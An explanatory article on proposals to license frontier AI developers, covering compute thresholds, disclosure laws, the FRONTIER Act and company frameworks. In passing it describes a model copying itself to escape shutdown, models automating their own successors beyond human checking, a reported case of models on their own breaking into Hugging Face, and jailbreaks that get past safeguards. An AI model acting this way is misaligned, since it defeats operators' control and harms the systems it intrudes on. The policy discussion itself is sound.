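# Licensing frontier AI developers, and the charge that warnings of danger are marketing

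## Frontier models, warnings of danger and the three questions in dispute

Frontier AI licensing is a proposed form of regulation that would make it illegal for a company to train or release one of the most capable AI models without a government license. Governments already license drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants in this way, but no US federal law requires a license for an AI model. Supporters base their case largely on warnings that new models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into vital computer systems. Many of the loudest warnings come from the companies that build the models. Critics reply that these companies exaggerate to sell products, to burden competitors, or out of a pessimism that is itself harmful.

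### Frontier models and their dangers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is about as capable as the best existing models, or more capable. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a letter, write a computer program and answer a question about chemistry, whereas older systems did a single job, such as recommending videos. Developers train the model on a huge collection of text and code. A program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts the next piece of text well. Further training shapes how it answers people.

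The term "frontier model" is "a moving relative benchmark", according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank. A frontier model of one year may be ordinary the next. The article puts three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, clearly ahead. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also train frontier models, as do the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

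*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early paper by academics and staff of several AI companies, defined the term differently, as a highly capable model that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Anyone who accepts this definition has half conceded that such models are dangerous, which is the first thing many critics deny. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advice from more than 100 experts, avoids this problem by defining the term by capability alone.

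A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could contribute to severe harm. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or a thief break in, though Anderljung and colleagues allowed that this skill might in the end help defenders more than attackers. They also pointed out that dangerous capabilities can emerge in training without the developer expecting them, so they wanted rules to cover models that might have such capabilities, before anyone knows whether they do.

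A developer's safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to keep people from using its model for harm. A company may train its model to refuse questions about nerve gas, run a second program that scans the answers, and close the accounts of users who keep asking. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as presenting the forbidden question as a scene from a novel.

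Most safeguards work only while the model stays on the developer's computers. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Users can retrain it to stop refusing requests, the developer cannot watch what they do with it, and nobody can recall the copies. Openness also lets researchers examine the model, hospitals run it without sending patient records to an outside company, and small firms build on it cheaply.

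A law also needs a way to identify the models it covers, if possible before they exist. Most legislators have settled on a compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These are counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including any later retraining, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI legislation. The European Union's AI Act applies its heaviest duties from 10²⁵ operations, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank.

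Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ in May 2026: Grok 3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It counted around fifteen more between that threshold and the one ten times lower. On that count, California's threshold covered neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind. This is an odd result for a law about frontier models, and it may be due more to how little developers publish about their training than to the models themselves.

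Compute is only a proxy for danger. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, in 2024, objecting that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. European regulators can impose the heaviest duties on a model that falls below their compute threshold. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a threshold of 10²⁵ operations combined with a test of company size. A developer would fall under the rules only if it also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

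### The four risks

Proposals for strict rules on frontier developers mostly leave fraud, fake images, bias and lost jobs to other laws. Anthropic limits its proposed duties to four risks, and most other proposals center on some or all of the same ones:

- Biological weapons: a person with no laboratory training gets step-by-step help from a model in growing and spreading a deadly virus.
- Cyberattack: a model finds an unknown flaw in the software of a water utility and writes the program that exploits it.
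- Loss of control: a model at work on a long task copies itself to outside computers and carries on after its operators have tried to shut it down.
- Automated AI research: a model designs and trains its successor, the successor does the same, and the people in charge no longer have time to check each step.

The evidence behind these illustrations is uneven. On biology, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That is weaker evidence than a demonstration that the models provide such help. On hacking, they report in the same survey growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI tools in real operations.

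Anthropic includes automated AI research among the dangers because it could speed up or enlarge the others, although it harms no one directly. None of the six state bills that CSIS compared lists automated research. All six cover cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and four cover loss of control. The European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law excludes risks from information that a person could find in much the same form without an AI model. This exception is relevant to many of the warnings, because a model that repeats a textbook adds little to what a would-be attacker already has.

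### The parties

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is most closely identified with the warnings. It withheld one model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of its hacking ability. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the model had shown AI to be a tool of "global and national strategic consequence", and that biological risks might soon follow. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of development, but rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

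OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, advocated licensing in 2023, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, responded favorably to Amodei's first essay on pacing in September 2026 (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and the third of the leading developers. Nvidia sells the chips that much of the industry uses to train its models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disagreed with Amodei all year about China and open-source AI (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

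David Sacks, a technology investor and President Trump's former AI czar, is a prominent critic of Anthropic's proposals. He wants product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline the companies, Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). In October he objected to a draft bill he attributed to Anthropic, arguing that its threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover much smaller startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

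The safety campaigns are advocacy groups that want public oversight of frontier developers. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), published a coalition letter in September asking Trump to release the government's confidential framework for reviewing new models. The advocates of open-weight models, who include academics, startups and some large companies, fear that licensing would in practice outlaw these models, which no developer can monitor or recall.

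The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, known as the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it access to new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements. The White House has mostly favored voluntary terms, with the major exception of its June 2026 restrictions on two Anthropic models. In September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as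 "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Three questions

The dispute among these parties mixes three questions: whether the warning is true, whether it justifies requiring a license, and whether the person giving the warning profits from it. Answering one does not settle the others, as an example from outside AI shows.

Suppose a locksmith tells the residents of a street that burglars are about, and offers to fit stronger locks. If the police have recorded nine break-ins there since the spring, her warning is true, and she makes money from it. If there have been no break-ins and she has misread a report about a street of the same name in another town, her warning is false, but she believes it, whether or not it sells any locks. She is lying only if she knows there are no burglars, and you can't tell from her sales whether she knows that.

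Suppose next that the burglars are real, and that she asks the town council to ban any lock that a board of experts has not approved. The rule might still be a bad one, because street lighting might do more for less money, the thieves might be coming through the windows, or the board might fill up with locksmiths who reject a rival's cheaper lock. Her profit doesn't make the rule bad, since it could still keep burglars out. But her interest gives the council good reason to read the police records itself before it votes, and to have somebody else draft the rule.

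The comparison with a locksmith is imperfect because Anthropic and OpenAI make the models they warn about. They know these models better than any outsider does, but critics can reply that they could stop selling them. Amodei answers that a careful company leading the field can push the others toward safer practices, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Even if this argument is persuasive, it concerns what a company should do given the danger and doesn't establish how large the danger is.

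Writers combine answers to the three questions in different ways. Karpf favors regulation and agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacks told both companies to slow down and stop asking for anything in return, a position compatible with believing every warning they have given. Fortune (2026) called Amodei's long January 2026 essay on AI's dangers as much a "novella-length marketing message" as a prophecy, but added that this did not make him insincere.

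The three questions also need different evidence. Tests of the models and records of real attacks help show whether a warning is true. The case for a license depends on what it would prevent that a milder rule would not, and on its drawbacks. Sales figures, share prices and the timing of announcements can show who gained. A model may still be dangerous even if a critic proves that the warning about it sold subscriptions. If the model can break into a bank, its developer still has to explain how licensing would prevent such an attack.

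### Turning points, 2019 to 2026

- February 2019: OpenAI announces the text generator GPT-2 and withholds the full version, citing possible misuse.
- 2023: OpenAI advocates licensing for powerful frontier models.
- September 2024: Governor Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks.
- April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from the public.
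- June 12, 2026: The US Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- September 29, 2026: Trump and six AI companies sign the White House accord.
- November 30, 2026: Amodei publishes his outline of a federal law on frontier AI.

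## What licensing means, from disclosure rules to control over training

People call several kinds of AI rule "licensing", but most of those now in force or before Congress don't require a developer to get permission to train or release a model. They may instead require it to publish a report, register, let someone test the model, or stop if the government orders it to.

These rules differ in what they forbid and in who bears the burden of proof, meaning who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Evidence about frontier models is often inconclusive, as it was in the biology tests of 2025. If a developer can't rule out that its model would help novices make a biological weapon, and the government can't prove that it would, then whether customers can buy the model depends on which rule applies.

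### Disclosure

A disclosure rule makes developers publish information about their models and their safety work. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a report covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the larger developers.

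SB 53 makes it unlawful to release a model without the required report, to mislead the public about its risks or, for larger companies, to break their own safety frameworks. The attorney general has to prove any violation. A company can still sell a model whose safety is in doubt if it discloses that doubt in its published assessment. Because each company writes its own framework, the law largely holds it to its own promises, which are easy to keep if they are vague.

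SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, was stricter. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. SB 1047 was still not a licensing bill, because the developer would have judged the risk itself, and the attorney general could have sued if the developer judged badly. SB 53 kept the written safety plan and dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

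New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes all three as enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that how California implements its law will matter outside the state too.

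### Registration and mandatory testing

A registration rule requires a company to tell the government that it exists and what it is training. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would make large frontier developers register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would keep a public list. Operating without registering would be unlawful. The government would learn which developers to watch, but a developer would not have to prove that its model is safe, so a model of doubtful safety could still go on sale. Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 that regulators who lack such information about developers may pick the wrong targets or write rules that backfire.

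Under European law, a company whose model uses more than 10²⁵ operations in training must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The law then presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties. The company may argue that its model is an exception, but on this one point, unusually, it bears the burden of proof. If it fails, it must meet the extra duties but keeps the right to sell the model.

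Mandatory testing goes further by requiring developers to let someone else examine their models. OpenAI's plan of June 2026 would require frontier developers to submit their models to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, but would give CAISI no veto. A developer would have to show only that the test took place. If CAISI's testers found that a model helps novices grow a virus, OpenAI could still lawfully release it, though doing so would be risky because the finding might come up later in a lawsuit.

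When a model is tested matters as much as who tests it. Anthropic's framework would require each developer it covers to engage at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law being enacted. The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models, question its staff and publish any disagreement. But its main task would be to review the risk report, which the developer would have to publish at least every six months. The developer could therefore release a new model between reviews with only its own assessment of that model.

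### The power to block a model

A blocking power lets the government stop or reverse a release that would otherwise be lawful. Developers may still go ahead without asking permission, so the government has to take the initiative, and it normally has to justify intervening.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan co-sponsors. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go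 to federal court in Washington. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations would be crimes.

The doubtful model would probably survive this procedure. The bill defines an imminent risk as a present or impending one, and "we could not rule it out" falls well short of that. A second congressional bill of July 2026 has a looser test. It would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems it deems capable of causing catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill's sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI's models, acting on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A model can be capable of harm for years without posing an imminent risk, so an official could use this power much earlier.

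The EU's AI Act combines all of these instruments without requiring a license, so a company doesn't need the European Commission's approval before it releases a model. Every maker of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some relief for open-weight models. Makers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

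### Licenses to deploy and licenses to develop

Under a license to deploy, a model stays off the market until an official approves it. The developer has to prove that the model meets the standard, so the model fails if the evidence is inconclusive. Under a blocking power, the same model could reach the market, even if the tests, the agency and the definition of danger were the same.

The idea reached a wide public in May 2023, when Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. He proposed a new agency that would license AI efforts above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licenses of companies that broke its safety standards. That September two members of the subcommittee, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for legislation. An independent oversight body would have licensed companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose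 models. It would also have licensed companies whose models serve high-risk uses such as facial recognition, including some models that are not frontier models. Licensed companies would have had to manage risks, test models before release, and report incidents. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their current AI bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

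Anderljung and colleagues worked out the idea more fully in July 2023. They compared a license to deploy with drug regulation, under which a company may sell a drug only after proper testing. A developer would get its license by showing that it met a set of safety standards, and would have to keep meeting them to retain it. They thought that such a rule might be excessive for the models of 2023, and that it would be warranted only where the evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and milder rules looked inadequate.

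A requirement for a license to develop makes it illegal to start training a model above a certain size without permission. Anderljung and colleagues considered such a requirement because someone could steal a model before its release, a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and some models may never go on sale. Other fields have similar rules. Experimental aircraft in the US need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, pass a security assessment and accept inspections.

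An applicant for a license to develop has no finished model to test, so it has to give evidence about the company and its plans: whether its computers are secure, whether staff record and report accidents, and what it expects the new model to be able to do. The license can therefore stop a careless company from training a model, but a careful company could still train one with a dangerous ability that nobody foresaw. Anderljung and colleagues suggested adding it to a license to deploy, which they thought might be inadequate on its own for models capable of large-scale harm.

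Control could start even earlier, with the hardware. In an example from Smith's *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Microsoft would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Alternatively, regulators could require only a deployment license and review the model's training before granting it. This would reduce paperwork, but the review would come too late to prevent a theft during training. A bill in the 118th U.S. Congress, which ended in January 2025, would have applied part of this idea by creating an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, companies that rent out computing power, and certain chips.

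No American statute imposes any of these licenses on frontier models, but a government can get much the same control without a statute. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) treats the administration's unpublished review framework as de facto licensing, meaning that developers must in practice get approval that no law requires.

### Licensing a company, a model or an evaluator

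A license can apply to a company, a model or an outside evaluator, and much confusion about the current bills comes from mixing these up.

Licensing a company works roughly like licensing a bank. One decision covers everything the company builds, so the regulator has fewer cases to decide, but each decision is drastic because a company that loses its license has to stop all its frontier work. Licensing a model is closer to approving a drug. The regulator can refuse one model and leave the rest of the business alone, but it then has to decide when a change to a model creates a new one, and developers change their models constantly. The same problem arises in the FRONTIER Act's disclosure rules. The Act treats a change as substantial if it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, as releasing the weights might, and leaves the exact criteria to the Under Secretary.

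Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would license only evaluators, not developers. A "very large" frontier developer would have to hire a licensed evaluator, a private company called an independent verification organization, to continually assess its safety work. A bad assessment would not by itself take a model off the market. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then consider an emergency order.

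The bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), requires an applicant for an evaluator's license to show that it is independent of the AI industry and to submit a plan of the tests and methods it will use. An evaluator loses its license if it misleads the government about the plan, seriously departs from it, loses its independence or lets its methods become obsolete. It also loses the license if models it has verified prove inadequately protected, unless it had reported the flaw and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This exception gives evaluators a good reason to report flaws in writing.

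The evaluator has to judge whether a developer's protections are acceptable, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. If a model has expected benefits of $5 billion and a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $100 million and the model passes. At a chance of 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model fails. No existing test can measure such a probability finely enough to tell these two cases apart, so two honest evaluators could reach opposite conclusions from the same results.

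Anthropic's framework also considers licensing evaluators, partly because of the risk of "evaluator shopping", in which developers pick the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones to developers at random, and that a common fund might pay the evaluators.

### The proposals of 2026

Four of the year's main proposals compare as follows. Only the FRONTIER Act is a bill.

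| Proposal | Developers covered | Who tests | Power to block | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework (June) | Over 10²⁵ operations, and either over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in AI research and development | The developer and at least one independent evaluator | Several options, including a ban on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already released | Several options, including a rule that the agency must sue |
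| OpenAI's plan (June) | Frontier developers, with the threshold still to be defined | CAISI | None | No refusal for a court to review |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Over 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for two tiers of larger companies | The developer, plus a licensed private evaluator for the largest companies | Emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce, for 45 and then 90 days | Hearing with the burden on the Secretary, then federal court |
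| Amodei's outline (November) | Frontier AI companies | Government agencies, private testers they license, or both, plus evaluators inside the companies | Release, internal use and training | A defined administrative process |

Anthropic published its framework with an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The framework gives several options for how an agency could block a model. The agency might impose penalties itself, or it might have to ask a court for them, with temporary measures for emergencies. Under one option, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", the agency could act only on listed violations, not on its own view of how dangerous a model is. These violations include a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk by the developer or the evaluator. This protects developers from a hostile or careless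 official. But if the developer and the evaluator it hired both call a model safe, and there is no other listed violation, the agency could not act even if its own scientists disagreed. It therefore matters a great deal who chooses the evaluator.

OpenAI's plan came out eight days before Anthropic's. A critique in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found the OpenAI plan's proposal to override state laws far more complete than its measurement methods, thresholds and arrangements for assessors. Companies would so be freed from state rules well before the federal tests were ready. OpenAI has since endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill goes beyond OpenAI's plan because it includes a blocking power. It would also override state laws on frontier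 developers' transparency, auditing and incident reporting, including laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Trahan's office.

The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which also covered topics such as job training and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released that draft in June. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and, after the Hugging Face incident, wanted to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). If the bill does not become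 law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

All the bill's duties start at 10²⁶ operations. A "large" developer must also have revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. For a "very large" developer, those figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The Under Secretary may raise any of these thresholds but may not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, as they have steadily done so far, the law will cover fewer of the models it was written for. By CSIS's count in May 2026, a threshold of 10²⁶ already missed both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's framework suggests that a test of capabilities might be needed later to address this problem.

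The second is a clause that makes emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It would give developers some protection against improvised bans, but it is unclear how much, because an official could still cite another ground, such as national security, for a measure like the export controls of June 2026.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body. Such a body can decide which tests a model should pass and what score counts as safe. All the other proposals, from disclosure to licensing, depend on that work. Whether a developer has to pass the tests depends on the law. Anderljung and colleagues pointed to European product safety law, in which regulation sets the general requirement and technical standards fill in the details.

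Amodei's November outline goes furthest because it covers models that a company never sells. The most important passages appear in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a commentary from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", a much lower bar than the FRONTIER Act's standard of imminent catastrophe. Anthropic's June framework had proposed blocking only deployment.

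Parekh called this "something close to a license to train". The description fits its reach but not quite its form, because a developer could apparently start training without asking first. Amodei favors blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. A statute would have to settle who must prove whether those improvements exist. If the developer must show them before it continues, the rule is a license for every model above those levels. If the agency must show that they are missing, the rule is a power to block, and a model can go ahead when the evidence is unclear.

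Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. During that time, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Suppose the period begins when training ends, on March 1. The developer could sell the model in March if no other rule prevented it, but its researchers could not use the model to help build the next one until April 30 under a 60-day wait, or May 30 under a 90-day wait. The rule targets automated AI research, one of the four risks on Anthropic's list. Lifland's group estimated that such a rule, if it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. They stressed the figure is very uncertain, and they want a longer wait. They also support the power to block, although they expect disputed judgments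 because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

On the same day as Amodei's outline, OpenAI's leaders published an essay calling for shared limits on how capable AI systems may become relative to people. Parekh noted that the essay didn't specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

### Three developers under Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's proposed duties would apply only to developers that meet the compute threshold and one of two financial thresholds, $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

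A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or word fragment) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Doubling the parameters raises the total to 1.8 × 10²⁵, well over the threshold. Suppose each of three developers has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

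The first is a large American lab that easily meets both parts of the rule, with $20 billion in AI revenue and $15 billion in research spending. It has offices, staff and bank accounts in the country, so an agency can fine it and a court can give it orders. Enforcement is most likely to fail because the agency lacks information, since the lab writes the risk reports and, unless the law provides otherwise, picks the evaluator.

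The second is a startup with $80 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending. It meets the compute threshold but not the revenue or research spending threshold, so none of Anthropic's proposed duties apply to it, whatever its model can do. The startup could afford the training run. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run takes about 21 million chip-hours and costs roughly $42 million, about a fifth of the company's research spending. The exemption spares small companies the cost of compliance, but it also exempts any dangerous model one of them builds. The FRONTIER Act would not cover this model either, because its training used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The company would have to notify the European Commission if it offered the model in the EU.

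The third is a foreign company that publishes open-weight models and has $2 billion in revenue. If more than a quarter of that revenue comes from AI, the company meets the rule. If most of the revenue comes from online shopping or phones, the company may not meet the rule unless its research spending qualifies it. Giving models away tends to keep AI revenue low, so research spending is the more useful test for such a company, but an American agency may be unable to check it.

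Even if the rule covers the company, it can decline to publish a risk report or to let an evaluator in, and if it has no American office or assets, the agency will struggle to collect a fine. A ban on releasing the model does little once thousands of people have downloaded the weights. American cloud companies may be running copies for their customers, but Anthropic's developer rules do not hold them responsible for a model they did not develop. The EU requires foreign makers of such powerful models to appoint a representative inside the Union, which at least gives regulators someone to contact. An American law could go further and forbid cloud companies to host a model that had not met the requirements, though anyone with enough hardware of their own could still run it.

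## The argument for licensing, premise by premise

Supporters of licensing rarely set out their whole argument in one place. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. Some frontier models can contribute to severe harm.
2. Most of that harm would fall on outsiders, and nobody could undo it.
3. Lawsuits and voluntary commitments will not prevent it.
4. Government review before release can stop a large enough share of it.
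5. Preventing that harm is worth more than the delays and wrongful refusals cost.

Premises 1 to 3 support some binding rule on frontier developers, but that rule could be compulsory insurance or a blocking power. The case for a license also needs premises 4 and 5, which are harder to establish.

### Severe harm to outsiders

The evidence of dangerous capabilities is strongest for hacking. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working programs to exploit them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, reports these figures in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine AI companies. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory vetting. He concedes that the catastrophes are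 still theoretical but says the capabilities are real.

Critics reply that a model can have a capability without causing harm. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws at a scale no person can match, and that anyone could download them. Defenders benefited a lot from these tools because they had better access to the systems they were testing. But the premise requires only that a model contribute to severe harm, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect real risk to schools, hospitals and power grids. Their objection is stronger against the idea that government review is the right response.

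Who suffers the harm matters because customers can partly protect themselves. If buyers know a product is risky, they pay less for it, which gives the maker a reason to fix it even if nobody sues. But a hospital that loses its records to a hacker may never have bought anything from the company whose model the hacker used.

Competition makes this worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs competing for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe at any one of them would ruin all three. Each lab gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only its own share of the danger. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule designed for the labs' joint benefit would lengthen this to 69 months. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario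 by the AI Futures Project and chose other inputs to fit it, so the model illustrates the incentive to race without measuring its strength. It also leaves out the public's losses in a disaster and customers' gains from faster progress.

A disaster would hurt the developer too. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, the whole American nuclear industry lost public trust, and an AI company might fear the same. But the damage to reputation would fall on every developer, so each has some reason to leave the expensive precautions to the others.

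Whether anyone could undo the harm depends on the kind of harm. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent transfer, engineers can patch a flaw, and a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. Nobody can recall a virus that is already spreading, or model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The premise is therefore most convincing for biological weapons and open-weight models, while the evidence of dangerous capabilities is strongest for hacking.

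### Lawsuits

An alternative to approval in advance is to let victims sue afterward, as David Sacks prefers. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell, gives four criteria for choosing between lawsuits and safety regulation. Scholars of AI liability still draw on his work.

He first asks who knows more about the danger. If a company understands its product better than any official, it can choose its own precautions under the threat of a lawsuit, whereas a regulator might order the wrong ones. AI developers know their models better than officials do, but officials know more about the attackers, partly from classified intelligence, which Sexton wants evaluators to consult.

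He also asks whether the company could pay. A firm with $1 billion in assets has no more to lose from a $100 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger one. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Trout was less sure about startups, including Anthropic, which then had about $2 billion in annual revenue.

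That doubt no longer applies to Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* But almost no company could pay for a $1 trillion disaster. Trout, who works for a company in AI insurance, also found that the economy is largely uninsured against AI catastrophes, because existing policies exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure.

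Third, people who fall ill from an engineered virus may never sue, because they may not learn that a model helped to make it, let alone whose model it was. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, gives the standard remedy. If courts hold a company liable in only a fraction q of the cases in which it does harm h, they should set damages at h/q, so that the company still expects to pay h on average. If the chance of tracing a $100 billion epidemic to the developer were one in ten, the correct damages would be $1 trillion, which the company could not pay.

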